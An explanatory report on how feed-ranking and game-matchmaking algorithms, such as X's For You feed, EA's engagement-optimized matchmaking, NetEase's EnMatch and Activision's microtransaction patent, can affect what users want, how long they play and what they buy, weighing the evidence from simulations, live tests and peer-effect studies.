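# How AI systems that select opponents or content can shape user preferences and purchasing

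## What these systems choose and what it means to change a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as videos, posts or products. A matchmaker is software that selects which players meet in an online game. The companies that run these systems usually earn money from their users through advertising, subscriptions or sales, so it matters whether the selections change what users later want and buy.

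When a player requests a new match, the matchmaker uses the player's past results to choose opponents from the others who are waiting, then starts the game. The player wins or loses, plays again or logs off, and perhaps buys something in the game's store. The company stores all this and updates the player's record before the next search. A social media feed works the same way. When a user opens it, the recommender system uses their history of clicks, likes and pauses to choose some posts from a very large stock, then adds the user's response to that history. Both systems repeatedly apply a selection policy, a rule that turns data about the user into a choice, and their earlier choices help produce that data.

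Three claims about policies that select opponents or content are easily confused but need separate evidence: that such a policy could change what users value, that a deployed policy does so, and that a company intends the change.

### How a recommender system ranks posts

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed with a description of each step. When a user opens the feed, the system fetches their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts, some from those accounts and some from others. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, a model converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports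 a pool of about 1,700 posts per request in the code that X released in 2025.

A second model predicts, for every remaining candidate, the probability of each of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a visit to the author's profile and a report to the moderators. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights that push a post down. The system then marks down repeated posts by the same author, sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest-ranked ones.

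The model estimates the probability that a user will like, repost or reply to a post, and the company decides how much weight each action gets, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* In the March 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the model gives post A a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, and gives post B 5%, 1% and 2%. Post A scores 0.255 and post B 0.305, so B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like A. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, A now scores 0.17 and B 0.135, so A ranks first. Reversals like this seem to be uncommon in practice. When Li and Gao simulated the feed with posts about the 2024 US election, the ranking under the 2026 weights had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one.

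Outsiders can check the structure of this calculation better than its contents. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the visible timeline and found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out of the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

### How a matchmaker uses skill ratings

A matchmaker needs a forecast of who will win. The classic source of one is the Elo rating, which goes back to Arpad Elo's work on chess in the 1950s. Every player carries a skill rating, a number estimated from past results. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

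E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give d = 0 and E = 0.5. If a player rated 1700 meets one rated 1500, d = 200, so E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316, or about 0.76. In a game without draws, E is the player's probability of winning, an interpretation that *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) makes precise. Elo used the normal distribution, and according to *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026), the logistic formula later replaced it because it is easier to compute.

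After the match, the rating moves by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 20, the favorite in the example gains 4.8 points for winning and drops 15.2 for losing, so upsets move ratings most. Many designers also let ratings move faster while they know little about a player. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) uses a K that shrinks as games accumulate. Glicko, a later system that *Hidden Elo* (2026) describes, stores a measure of uncertainty with each rating.

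Commercial matchmakers adapt the idea, and Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes how the company does so in Call of Duty, a series of team shooting games. Each player's rating depends on their own performance compared with everyone else in the match, and an unlikely result again changes it more. Every five seconds, the matchmaker goes through the players who are searching. It ranks the other players for each one by a distance that combines location, skill and controller type, and tries to fill a match from the nearest. As a search continues, it loosens its limits on skill differences sooner than its limits on connection quality, which Activision treats as the top priority. Once the group is complete, it compares the possible ways to form two teams and picks the one with the smallest gap in total skill. Small gaps matter a lot, since replacing one of twelve median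 players with a player at the 80th percentile gives that player's team a better than 70% chance of winning.

Equal-skill matchmaking, which pairs players with similar ratings, pulls everyone's win rate toward one half, but a player's results still vary from night to night. A player has a 1/32 chance, about 3%, of losing five perfectly even matches in a row, so in a game with millions of players, long losing streaks are common even when nobody arranges them.

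### Objectives, and why they consist of behavior

The objective of a selection policy is the quantity that its makers build or train it to increase. Often this is a measure of engagement, such as clicks, watch time, matches played or return visits. Churn occurs when a user stops using the product for a set period, which is a few hours in some studies and permanent in others. Engagement-optimized matchmaking pairs players to minimize predicted churn, whether or not the match is even.

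A company that "maximizes engagement" may do so at several levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four: company-wide goals, such as daily users or revenue; team goals for six to twelve months, measured against users who did not receive the new features; short experiments that decide whether a change launches; and the predictions inside the ranking formula. In Call of Duty, for example, the step that balances the teams uses only team size and skill. But Activision compares versions of its matchmaker partly by how many players return within 14 days and how often they quit in the middle of a match, so a rule that contains no term for engagement can still be kept because of its effect on engagement.

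Satisfaction is hard to measure directly. Activision says there is "no direct measure" for fun, so it relies on play time, quit rates, match outcomes and player surveys. Surveys measure the right thing but yield very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows under videos: "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears in about 0.5% of views, because showing it more often would annoy people, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. That comes to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view produces a watch time.

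Long-term loyalty is hard for ranking systems to use as a signal because return visits are sparse, come late and depend only slightly on any single recommendation, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains. These systems therefore rely on what users do within seconds or minutes.

Money also affects which measure a platform optimizes. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time around 2011 and 2012, and *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) gives two compatible explanations: watch time rewards misleading thumbnails less, and it converts directly into advertising. A defender of behavioral measures can add that people tend to leave services they dislike. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, takes the view that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. That seems fair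 for a subscription that dissatisfied customers can cancel, but less so where habit keeps people coming back.

### Four routes from an encounter to a purchase

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Clicks and purchases are evidence of revealed preferences, and Kuaishou's questionnaire collects stated ones. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) lists known faults in both. People misreport what they like, and the wording of a question influences their answers. They also choose less than rationally, and only among the options available to them. This last limit matters especially here because those options depend on the selection policy. For example, a user whose feed never contains jazz cannot reveal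 a liking for it through their choices.

Ashton and Franklin also object that the word "preference" is used too broadly, to cover beliefs about the world, moods, and an ordering of alternatives. This confusion matters in practice for purchases, because quite different changes can lead to the same sale.

The simplest way a system can influence a purchase is by supplying information. A commuter sees a video about folding bicycles, learns that one fits under a desk, and buys it, though the commuter's tastes haven't changed. A purchase can also come from a temporary state of mind. A player who has just lost four matches in a row buys a stronger weapon out of frustration, but would not have bought it after a night's sleep.

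Exposure can also cause a preference shift in the strict sense, a lasting change in what a person values. Someone whose feed fills with film photography for months comes to love grainy pictures, and a year after leaving the platform would still pay more for an old camera than they would have before seeing that feed. Finally, an encounter can make an item more useful by changing the person's situation. If the player of a card game keeps meeting opponents who field flying creatures, a card that stops flying creatures becomes a better way to win, but the player cares about winning exactly as much as before.

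Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns users to one of two selection policies and finds more purchases in one group. This result is consistent with all of these explanations, but three further steps would distinguish them. The table shows what should happen to the difference between the groups after each step.

| Route | Everyone receives full information about the item | Time passes | The original situation returns |
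|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Disappears | Lasts while people remember | Remains |
| Passing state | Remains | Fades | Remains until the mood passes |
| Lasting taste | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Changed situation | Remains | Lasts as long as the situation | Disappears |

Choices are the easiest measure to observe, but the least useful for distinguishing the routes. Ratings exclude the effects of price and availability, but a bad mood lowers them and new facts change them. Willingness to pay, the highest price a person would accept for an item, expresses the change in money and allows comparisons between people. It also rises when the item becomes more useful, since the card player would sincerely offer more for the card. Ratings and willingness to pay become evidence about taste when the experimenter has informed both groups, waited, and asked everyone about using the item in the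 same situation.

The best check on whether an effect lasts is how people behave later without the system, provided it no longer influences what they see. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomized field experiment, followed a temporary campaign on a platform and found that engagement stayed changed after the campaign ended. This appeared to be because the recommender had learned from what users did during the campaign and reallocated their feeds. Anyone who looked only at activity on the platform could have mistaken this for a change in the users themselves. Habit can also mislead, because a person may keep opening an app without valuing it any more than before, so later behavior is more informative when combined with a rating or a price. Few studies follow users after the system is removed. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly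 Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports little or no published work on how long an effect lasts once an intervention stops.

### Notation for the loop

Let s be the user's state, meaning everything about the user that affects the next response, including tastes, beliefs, mood, habits, recent wins and losses, and the circumstances in which the user plays or buys. The selection policy picks an encounter a, which is an opponent or an item. The user gives a response r, such as a click, a rematch or a purchase, and ends up in a new state s′, which is the starting state for the next turn of the loop. The four routes differ in whether the encounter changes the user's beliefs, mood, tastes or circumstances.

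A company can only estimate s from past encounters and responses, and the estimate can change while the user stays the same. The player rated 1700 who loses to the player rated 1500 drops 15.2 points but is as good at the game as before. A user's taste can also change without affecting the data until the user responds to an item that reveals the change. According to Ashton and Franklin, this makes it hard to interpret a recommender that keeps learning. Its predictions may improve because the system has learned about its users, because the users have changed on their own, or because the system has led them to behave in ways that raise its objective.

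A myopic selection policy picks the opponent or content with the highest expected immediate reward, without considering how that choice will change the user. A long-horizon policy maximizes total reward over many future encounters. That total depends on how the user's state changes over time, which can give the policy an incentive to change the user.

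## How matchmakers optimize for win rate or continued play

Equal-skill matchmaking is designed to even out win rates, but a matchmaker can be designed to keep people playing instead. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a study from the American game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), showed how to do this. Its engagement-optimized matchmaking policy is myopic, because it considers only the next match.

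### Choosing pairs by churn risk

The method starts with a skill model that forecasts match results. EA used Glicko ratings for this in an unnamed one-on-one game. A churn model then estimates how likely each player is to stop after a given result. In this study, churn meant starting no further one-on-one match within eight hours. The churn model used logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs were the results, goal differences and timing of the player's last ten matches, the number of matches played over the past eight hours, day, week and month, and the result of the coming match.

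Nobody knows that last input in advance, so the method averages over the possible results. Let c(s, o) be the probability that a player in state s stops after outcome o. If players i and j meet, the sum of their risks is

c_ij + c_ji = Σ P(o) × [c(s_i, o) + c(s_j, o′)]

where o runs over a win, a draw and a loss for player i, and o′ is the same result from j's side. This formula contains a strong assumption, which is that an opponent affects a player's decision to stay only by changing the chance of each result. A friendly rival and an abusive one count the same if they win equally often.

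Now picture every waiting player as a point, with a line between each two players that carries their summed risk. The matchmaker needs a set of lines that touches every player exactly once and has the smallest possible total:

M* = the pairing M that minimizes Σ (c_ij + c_ji) over all pairs (i, j) in M

Mathematicians call this pairing problem minimum-weight perfect matching. Four players can pair off in three ways and ten players in 945, so checking every option quickly becomes impractical, but known algorithms find the exact answer in time that grows with the cube of the number of players.

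How well fair matches do by this measure depends on what drives churn. Suppose it depends only on the result of the match just played, and that even matches end in draws more often. Equal-skill matchmaking is then the best possible rule if

c(win) + c(loss) > 2 × c(draw)

because two players who draw are less likely to leave than a winner and a loser. If the inequality points the other way, equal-skill matchmaking is the worst possible rule. In a game without draws, every match produces one winner and one loser, so the total is the same whoever plays whom. EA's game was close to this last case, since about 20% of its matches were draws whatever the skill gap. Opponents also make no difference if churn depends only on a player's state before the match, in which case random pairing does as well as any other.

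A matchmaker can therefore increase continued play only if the same result affects different players differently. EA's data suggest that it does. The share of players who stopped for at least seven days was 5.1% after three straight losses, but only 2.6% to 2.7% after two losses and then a win. It was 4.9% after two wins and then a loss, and 3.7% after three wins.

In a simplified example without draws, Ana has lost two matches in a row and Ben has won two. If Ana wins their match, her risk of quitting is about 2.65% and Ben's is 4.9%, for a total of 7.55%. If Ben wins, Ana's risk is 5.1% and Ben's is 3.7%, for a total of 8.8%. If p is Ana's chance of winning, the expected total is (8.8 − 1.25p)%, which falls as p rises. A matchmaker that minimizes this total would therefore give Ana a weaker opponent rather than an equal one.

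A win lowers Ana's risk of quitting by 2.45 percentage points and Ben's by only 1.2. Each match has only one winner, so minimizing churn means steering wins toward the players whose risk falls most. Suppose two players like Ana, rated 1700, and two like Ben, rated 1500, are waiting. Equal-skill pairing gives a total risk of 16.35%. Pairing each Ana with a Ben gives the Anas a 76% chance of winning and lowers the total to 15.7%, which keeps one more player from quitting in about every 150 such groups of four. If the Anas are rated 1500 and the Bens 1700, the same pairing raises the total to 17%, so equal-skill pairing is better. The method can help someone on a losing streak only if a weaker player whose risk rises less after a loss is also waiting, so the weakest players have the least to gain from it.

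These churn rates are correlations. People who have just lost three matches may also be less skilled or more tired than people who haven't, and an arranged win would not change their skill or tiredness. *Match experiences affect interest* partly addresses this problem by using fixed effects, which remove stable differences between players. It covers about six million matches by more than 262,000 players of Everybody's Marble. Churn rose after matches against much stronger opponents. Weaker opponents reduced churn more than equal ones did, but frequent wins were associated with more churn.

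An easy match after a losing streak doesn't show what a matchmaker is optimizing for, because equal-skill matchmaking also produces slightly easier matches after losses. Under the Elo formula with K = 20, two losses in even matches lower a player's rating by 20 points. The next opponent is then 20 points weaker, and a player whose ability hasn't changed has a 53% chance of winning. *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games* (Li, Qu and Xu, 2026) describes a policy that chooses opponents and adjusts the strength of the game's characters so that matches look fair in advance and outcomes turn out even. In a case study based on the mobile game Clash Royale, the policy scored more than 35% better on a combined measure of these two goals than a baseline inferred from real data. A rule that evens out results could also favor someone who has been losing, even if it doesn't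 take into account whether players quit.

### What the Electronic Arts simulation found

EA tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches that 1.68 million people played in the first half of 2016. Each round began with a pool of players whose states came from those matches. The program paired them, used the skill model to simulate results and the churn model to simulate departures, then counted the players who remained. The table gives the average number of players retained per round, over 10,000 rounds.

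| Pool | Random pairing | Equal-skill | Engagement-optimized | Gain over equal-skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.81 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.97 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.09 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.09 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.65 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

The EOMM paper reports an average gain of 0.7% over equal-skill matchmaking across the four larger pools. (The percentages it gives for each of those pools match the comparison with random pairing instead, but the average is the same for both comparisons.) With the smallest pool included, the average gain is about 0.3%.

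The result for the smallest pool is strange because the simulation uses the same churn model to decide who leaves as the method uses to minimize departures, so on average the method can't do worse than another way of pairing the same players. The paper suggests that randomness matters more in small pools. But the shortfall of 0.62 players is almost nine times the standard error expected over 10,000 rounds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The equal-skill figure seems to be the anomaly, because that rule kept 52.5% of players in the pool of 100 and between 51.8% and 52.0% in all the others. An unexplained discrepancy of this size in the table is a reason for some caution about a gain of 0.7%.

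Using one churn model for both purposes also means the simulation can test only whether the algorithm finds good pairs if the model is right, not whether real people would stay when the matchmaker arranges their wins.

The paper then extrapolates that if every round keeps 0.7% more players, 20 rounds within eight hours should keep 1.007^20 times as many, or about 15% more. The simulation never tested this, because it drew a new pool for each round and didn't follow players into the next match. It therefore missed the later effects of the losses it gave to opponents whenever it arranged a win. Its retention rate is an even bigger problem. About 48% of players left after each round, and at that rate only about two in a million would still be playing after 20 rounds, so 15% more would still be almost nobody. People who play 20 matches in one evening are not average players, but the simulation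 gives no separate estimate for them.

*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) presents a model that follows players from match to match. The online appendix to the full paper, later published in Management Science, proves that total play is finite under any matchmaking policy if no new players arrive. The weakest players win at most half their matches, whoever they face. Each eventually has a losing streak long enough to make quitting possible, so their expected number of matches is finite. Players one level up can win more than half the time only against the weakest players, and those matches eventually run out. The same argument then applies to every higher level.

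The proof rules out a benefit that grows without limit, which Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei interpret the EOMM paper as conjecturing. It doesn't rule out a 15% lead after 20 rounds, because the total benefit could still be finite.

### Planning many matches ahead

The simplest version of this model has two skill levels. Strong players always beat weak ones, players of the same level each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good. Call players safe if they won their last match and at risk if they lost it. Under equal-skill matchmaking, the expected number of further rounds for which they stay is

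v(safe) = 1 + ½ v(safe) + ½ v(at risk)

v(at risk) = ½ + ½ v(safe)

A safe player always survives the next match, then has an equal chance of staying safe or becoming at risk. A player at risk has a 50% chance of surviving the next match, and becomes safe if they do. On average, a safe player survives 5 more matches and a player at risk survives 3.

The matchmaker can retain more players by pairing strong players at risk of quitting with weak players who are safe. The strong player wins and becomes safe, and the weak player loses but stays, now at risk. With fair matches, half of those strong players would have quit immediately. If a game contained only these two groups in equal numbers, this pairing would retain 4/3 as many players after one round as equal-skill matchmaking, the largest one-round advantage possible in the model.

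The optimal policy's largest long-run advantage over fair matching, a ratio of 3/2, arises from the same starting point. Under fair matching, a strong player at risk and a safe weak player stay for 8 further rounds in total, 3 for the strong player and 5 for the weak one. The optimal policy raises the total to 12. Applying the model's equations to each group separately shows that strong players now stay for 9 rounds on average and weak players for only 3, so weak players leave sooner than they would under fair matching.

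Weak players are still valuable under the optimal policy. When strong players are plentiful, one more safe weak player adds 9 rounds to the population's total play, compared with 5 under equal-skill matchmaking, because that player can take a loss that would have made a strong player quit. When there are very many at-risk weak players, the policy also matches some of them against at-risk strong players, which makes the weak players certain to leave. This gains nothing over fair matching in the next round, but it increases play later because the strong players can keep going for a long time with so many weak opponents available.

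The largest possible gain is smaller in games where strong players sometimes lose to weak ones, and it disappears when skill has no effect on results. The gain grows in proportion to the number of skill levels.

For a more realistic estimate, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei fitted a version of the model with many skill levels to data from Lichess, a free chess site. *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports a dataset of 5.4 million matches and a gain of 4% to 6% over equal-skill matchmaking. The release also mentions gains of up to 50%, but that figure is the 3/2 limit of the two-level model, not a forecast for any real game.

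The online appendix varies the starting mix of strong and weak players, and the optimal policy gains between 3.2% and 6.9%. The better of two myopic rules achieves at least about 95% of that gain, so looking far ahead adds little on these data. Random pairing does worse than equal-skill matchmaking in every case, by 1.5% to 7.8%. The two were about equal in EA's simulation, possibly because it starts afresh every round and so can't show the build-up of long losing streaks that random opponents tend to give weak players.

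As in the EA study, these percentages were calculated from past data and not tested in a trial with Lichess players. The calculations assume that people would respond to arranged matches as they did to ordinary ones.

The same model covers two other ways of influencing results. One is to give players at risk a computer-controlled opponent, or bot, that they can usually beat. If a share α of their matches are against bots, and p is the chance that a player quits after such a match, the probability of staying under equal-skill matchmaking is

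α × (1 − p) + (1 − α) × ½

With α = 0.2 and p = 0.1, this rises from 50% to 58%. In the model, p can change with the share of bots, so more bots aren't always better. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei prove that a matchmaker that also chooses human opponents well never needs a larger share of bots than one that matches players of equal skill. On the chess data, the reduction in the percentage of bots is 3% in the published version, compared with 15% in the 2022 abstract.

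The other is pay-to-win, which lets people buy strength. In the model, some weak players who have just lost a match pay to become strong. If strong players are already at least as numerous as weak ones, this reduces total play because it leaves fewer of the weak opponents that the optimal policy relies on. The company then benefits only if each paying player brings in enough revenue. If nearly everyone is weak, pay-to-win can increase total play by creating some strong players to pair with the rest. When the objective includes revenue, the best policy also gives weak opponents to strong players who pay before giving any to non-paying strong players in the same position. The model assumes, rather than shows, that people buy after losing.

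### Players who stop after winning

A win makes a sizable minority of chess players less likely to continue, whereas in the models described so far it makes players more likely to continue. *Call It a Day* (Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili, 2020) studied 35.5 million fast games by 13,027 Chess.com users. It divided each person's games into sessions, separated by breaks of at least 30 minutes, and compared the win rate in the last game of a session with the win rate in the games between the first and the last. If results didn't affect when people stop, the two rates would be about equal.

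About 60% of players were loss-stoppers, who tend to leave after a defeat. Their win rate in the last game was lower by more than five percentage points. About 25% were win-stoppers, who tend to play on until they win, and their win rate in the last game was higher by more than five points. The types were fairly stable, with 81% of loss-stoppers and 67% of win-stoppers still in the same group a year later.

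In the behavioral model that Avoyan and colleagues fitted to these data, a loss roughly doubles a loss-stopper's chance of ending the session and reduces a win-stopper's by more than half. In the pooled data, these opposite effects mostly cancel out, and people are just 20% less likely to stop after a win than after a loss.

A win lowers Ana's churn risk but would raise a win-stopper's, so a matchmaker that minimizes churn should make win-stoppers lose more often. Avoyan and colleagues simulated such a rule for players with average ratings between 900 and 1300. It gave loss-stoppers somewhat weaker opponents and win-stoppers somewhat stronger ones, and filled the remaining places with players of neither type. The simulated players played 5.44% more games. With no limit on rating gaps, the increase was at least 62%, but the rule then matched players with very low ratings against those with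 very high ones. Avoyan and colleagues doubt that this version would work in practice, because people might notice the pattern or lose interest. The published paper, *Behavioral Market Design for Online Gaming Platforms* (2025), keeps the conclusion that such matching can substantially change how long people play.

The predicted gain therefore depends heavily on how much unfairness the designer will accept. The number of games played is also a doubtful measure of enjoyment, because the rule makes one person win and another lose to keep both playing.

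### Tests on real players

In early 2024, Activision ran the Deprioritize Skill Test in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. For a month, it loosened the limits on skill differences in matches for half of the players in North America and kept the standard settings for the other half. Skill still played some part in the looser version. Activision then divided the players into ten groups by skill and compared how many players in each group came back within 14 days.

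Fewer players returned in the nine lower groups, which make up 90% of players, and more returned in the top 10%. Activision says the effect "may appear small" but expects it to compound as weaker players leave and average players become the new bottom of the range. A month is too short to test that prediction.

Looser matching helped the best players, who got easier opponents, and hurt the weakest. Players in the bottom 80% by skill quit more matches before the end, and only the top 10% quit noticeably less. Lopsided results became more common for everyone. Kills per minute fell for the bottom 20% to 30% of players, showed no significant change for the next 60%, and rose for the top 10%.

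In another Activision test, in the 2019 edition of Modern Warfare, looser skill matching also reduced the number of people playing. The number still fell when the company protected the least skilled 25% of players and loosened matching only for everyone else, which suggests that average players benefit from skill matching too. When Activision made matching tighter than usual in Modern Warfare III, quit rates fell for 90% of players, but the most skilled had a worse experience, and the company kept its existing settings.

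These tests contradict the claim that fair matches cause players to leave, if the alternative is a matchmaker that gives less weight to skill. They agree with the Lichess calculations, in which random pairing did worse than equal-skill matchmaking. Activision had an interest in defending its system and chose which results to publish, and people from the two halves of the test sometimes played together, which complicates the comparison. Still, similar tests over five years found effects in the same direction, and looser and tighter limits had opposite effects, as expected if skill matching is the cause.

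Looser limits on skill gaps allow uneven matches of every kind, and weak players suffer most of the resulting defeats. The EOMM paper's claim concerns a matchmaker that instead creates particular uneven matches, for people whose recent results suggest that a win or a loss will keep them playing. Call of Duty's tests don't include such a system, so they can't show whether it would retain more players than fair matching.

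Later engagement matchmakers have estimated the player's state in more detail. *Level Up*, which used data from an international game company, models engagement as a hidden condition that changes over time, infers it from how people play, and matches players to maximize play. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese game company NetEase, extended the approach to team games. In its data, quitting was related to a player's role as well as to the result. After three straight losses, 8.4% of people who had played a main role each time left the game, compared with 6.2% of those who had played a support role. After three wins, 4.9% of main-role players left, compared with 5.9% of support players.

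EnMatch trains a neural network to predict whether each player will start another match within 30 minutes. A second network learns by trial and error to assemble teams that raise the total of those predictions. Designers can rule out very large skill gaps in advance, which prevents some hopeless matches.

NetEase tested EnMatch and other matchmaking algorithms on live players for two weeks, giving each an equal share of the traffic. The tests used a basketball game with three players a side and a role-playing game with fifteen. In the basketball game, the two algorithms that aimed at fairness produced about 196,000 and 198,000 matches, while the four that aimed at engagement produced between 215,000 and 223,000. In the role-playing game, the fairness algorithms produced just under 51,000 matches each, and the engagement algorithms produced between 53,700 and 59,100. Optimizing for engagement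 thus led to roughly 6% to 17% more matches, depending on the algorithms compared. EnMatch produced the most matches in both games.

The live test is much better evidence than a simulation because real people decided whether to continue. It supports the claim that a matchmaker built to prolong play can keep people playing more than one built for fairness, at least over two weeks in these two games. However, Wang and colleagues report the totals without error margins, and the test counted matches without asking players whether they enjoyed them. In an earlier comparison from a three-a-side game, teams with mixed skill levels chatted more and gave one another more upvotes than evenly skilled teams. They also gave fewer downvotes when they won, but slightly more when they lost.

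## How the choice of opponents can affect spending

A matchmaker that predicts who will keep playing could also predict who will buy. The EOMM paper mentions spending as another objective for its method. In 2017, Activision received a US patent on a matchmaker that groups players to encourage purchases.

### A patent for matches that sell items

Marr, Kaplan and Lewis (2017), in *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, describe a way to increase microtransactions, which are small purchases inside a game. Activision applied for the patent, number 9,789,406, in May 2015. Its first claim amounts to a short algorithm:

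1. Find an item that a player lacks but may want, either because the player's profile suggests an interest or because the item would be useful on a particular level.
2. Find a second player who has the item.
3. Put the two in the same match, on the basis of the first player's likely interest and the second player's ownership.
4. Record in the first player's profile whether a purchase follows.

In one of the patent's examples, a beginner wants to become an expert sniper, so the matchmaker adds a highly skilled sniper to the beginner's match to encourage the beginner to buy the rifle the expert uses. The expert can be an opponent or a teammate, because the patent uses "match" for any grouping of players. The first claim doesn't require the beginner to lose, although a later claim adds that the item's owner should be the more skilled player.

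The method can run inside an ordinary matchmaker. Activision's design gives each possible grouping a score, a weighted sum of factors such as connection speed and player preferences. In the patent's worked example, connection speed has a value of 8 and a weight of 0.75, and preferences have a value of 4 and a weight of 0.25, so the score is 7. To bring two players together, the system changes a value or a weight until their score is high enough. Suppose the rifle's owner has a slightly slower connection, with a value of 7. That grouping scores 6.25 and loses to the first. If the system raises the second grouping's preference value from 4 to 8, the score becomes 7.25 and the system matches the beginner with the rifle's owner, though the beginner could notice only a little more delay.

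Because the system records each player's purchases and refusals, it can choose later matches based on what has led that player to buy, even if nothing in the system explains why those matches worked.

A second claim covers people who have already bought something. The matchmaker places the buyer in a match that suits the new item. Marr and colleagues explain that if the item is a weapon, a match in which it is "highly effective" gives the player "an impression that the particular weapon was a good purchase", which may lead to more purchases.

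Selecting a player's matches can affect spending by giving the player a biased sample of evidence about an item. Suppose a rifle raises its owner's win rate from 50% to 60% on two of a game's eight maps and makes no difference on the other six. If maps are chosen at random, the rifle adds an average of 2.5 percentage points. A buyer who gets only the two good maps sees a gain of 10 points, four times the true average, even though the wins are real. Showing the buyer the win rates for all eight maps would correct the mistake, so the selection has changed the buyer's beliefs rather than their preferences.

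Activision denied using the system when the patent became public in October 2017. According to GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions*, a spokesperson called it an "exploratory patent" from a research team that worked independently of the game studios, and said, "It has not been implemented in-game." Kotaku's *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions* (2017) reported a similar denial from Bungie, which developed Destiny, a shooting game that Activision published at the time.

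A patent is evidence that a company thought an idea was worth protecting, but not that the idea works. The idea in this patent is based on the assumption that beginners will want what experts have.

### Whether players copy strangers' purchases

*In the Company of Strangers* (Jo, Sunder and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed purchase and play records from a large South Korean gaming platform to estimate how anonymous peers in a competitive online game affect a player's spending. When the peers' spending rose by 10%, the player's own spending rose by 0.7%.

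Players might copy strangers because they want to learn which items are worth having, because an item that everyone has comes to seem normal, or because they don't want to fall behind their rivals. Jo and colleagues tested learning against rivalry and found support only for learning, even though the players were competing with one another. Players who knew least about the game copied most, as expected if people copy to learn. *Social Proof Marketing in the Company of Strangers* (2026), a summary from the Daniels School at Purdue, the lead author's university, lists all three mechanisms as findings, but the abstract of Jo and colleagues' article supports only learning.

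The effect was also stronger for items that other players can easily see. Learning could explain this, since players can't learn from purchases they don't notice, but a norm would also spread faster through visible items. The result for inexperienced players is better evidence for learning, though newcomers may also be especially keen to fit in.

Players who meet in a game may spend alike without influencing each other. A sale can raise everyone's spending in the same week, and a matchmaker that groups people by skill may also group heavy spenders together if they tend to be the more dedicated players. Goetz and Lu (2022), in *Peer Effects from Friends and Strangers*, avoided this grouping problem by using random matchmaking in an online game, so that chance decided who met a heavy spender. Their design comes closest to testing the patent's premise that changing only the choice of other players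 can affect a player's purchases.

Friends seem to matter more than strangers. *Do Your Online Friends Make You Pay?*, a randomized experiment on a social network with free and paid versions, found that a friend who adopts the paid version raises a user's odds of buying it by more than 60%. If 1% of users would have bought it anyway, about 1.6% would buy it with such a friend. A matchmaker has less control over this influence because people usually choose their own friends. However, the patent mentions clan leaders as influential players to pair with beginners, and members of a clan know one another.

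*Social Dollars in Online Communities*, by Park, Rishika and colleagues, studied an online role-playing game and counted players who had teamed up as connected. Spending by a player's connections raised the player's own spending, more so on items bought for fun or appearance than on items that improve performance. Newcomers followed their friends most when buying performance items, which again suggests that they were learning what works. Experienced players did so most when buying items for fun or appearance. Since they already know the game, shared taste or a wish to look good in front of people they know explains this better than learning does. The data are observational, but Park and colleagues used several methods to separate influence from the tendency of similar people to team up.

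A purchase made under someone else's influence may also be worth less to the buyer. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) reports that people on Steam, an online game store, were more likely to buy a game in the same week as their friends, especially old friends. But those who bought without the influence of an old friend or a central member of the network later spent more time playing. They may have been keener on the game from the start. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every extra sale as a sign that the buyer has come to value the item.

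### What this influence is worth to a matchmaker

The estimate from South Korea gives a rough idea of how much a matchmaker could gain by choosing opponents who spend more. Let b be what a player spends with the usual peers, and let m be the factor by which the matchmaker raises the peers' spending. If the estimate holds over a wide range, then

own spending = b × m^0.07

Doubling the peers' spending would raise the player's own by about 5%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about 17%. Both increases in peer spending are much larger than the small differences the estimate describes, so these results are illustrations, not forecasts.

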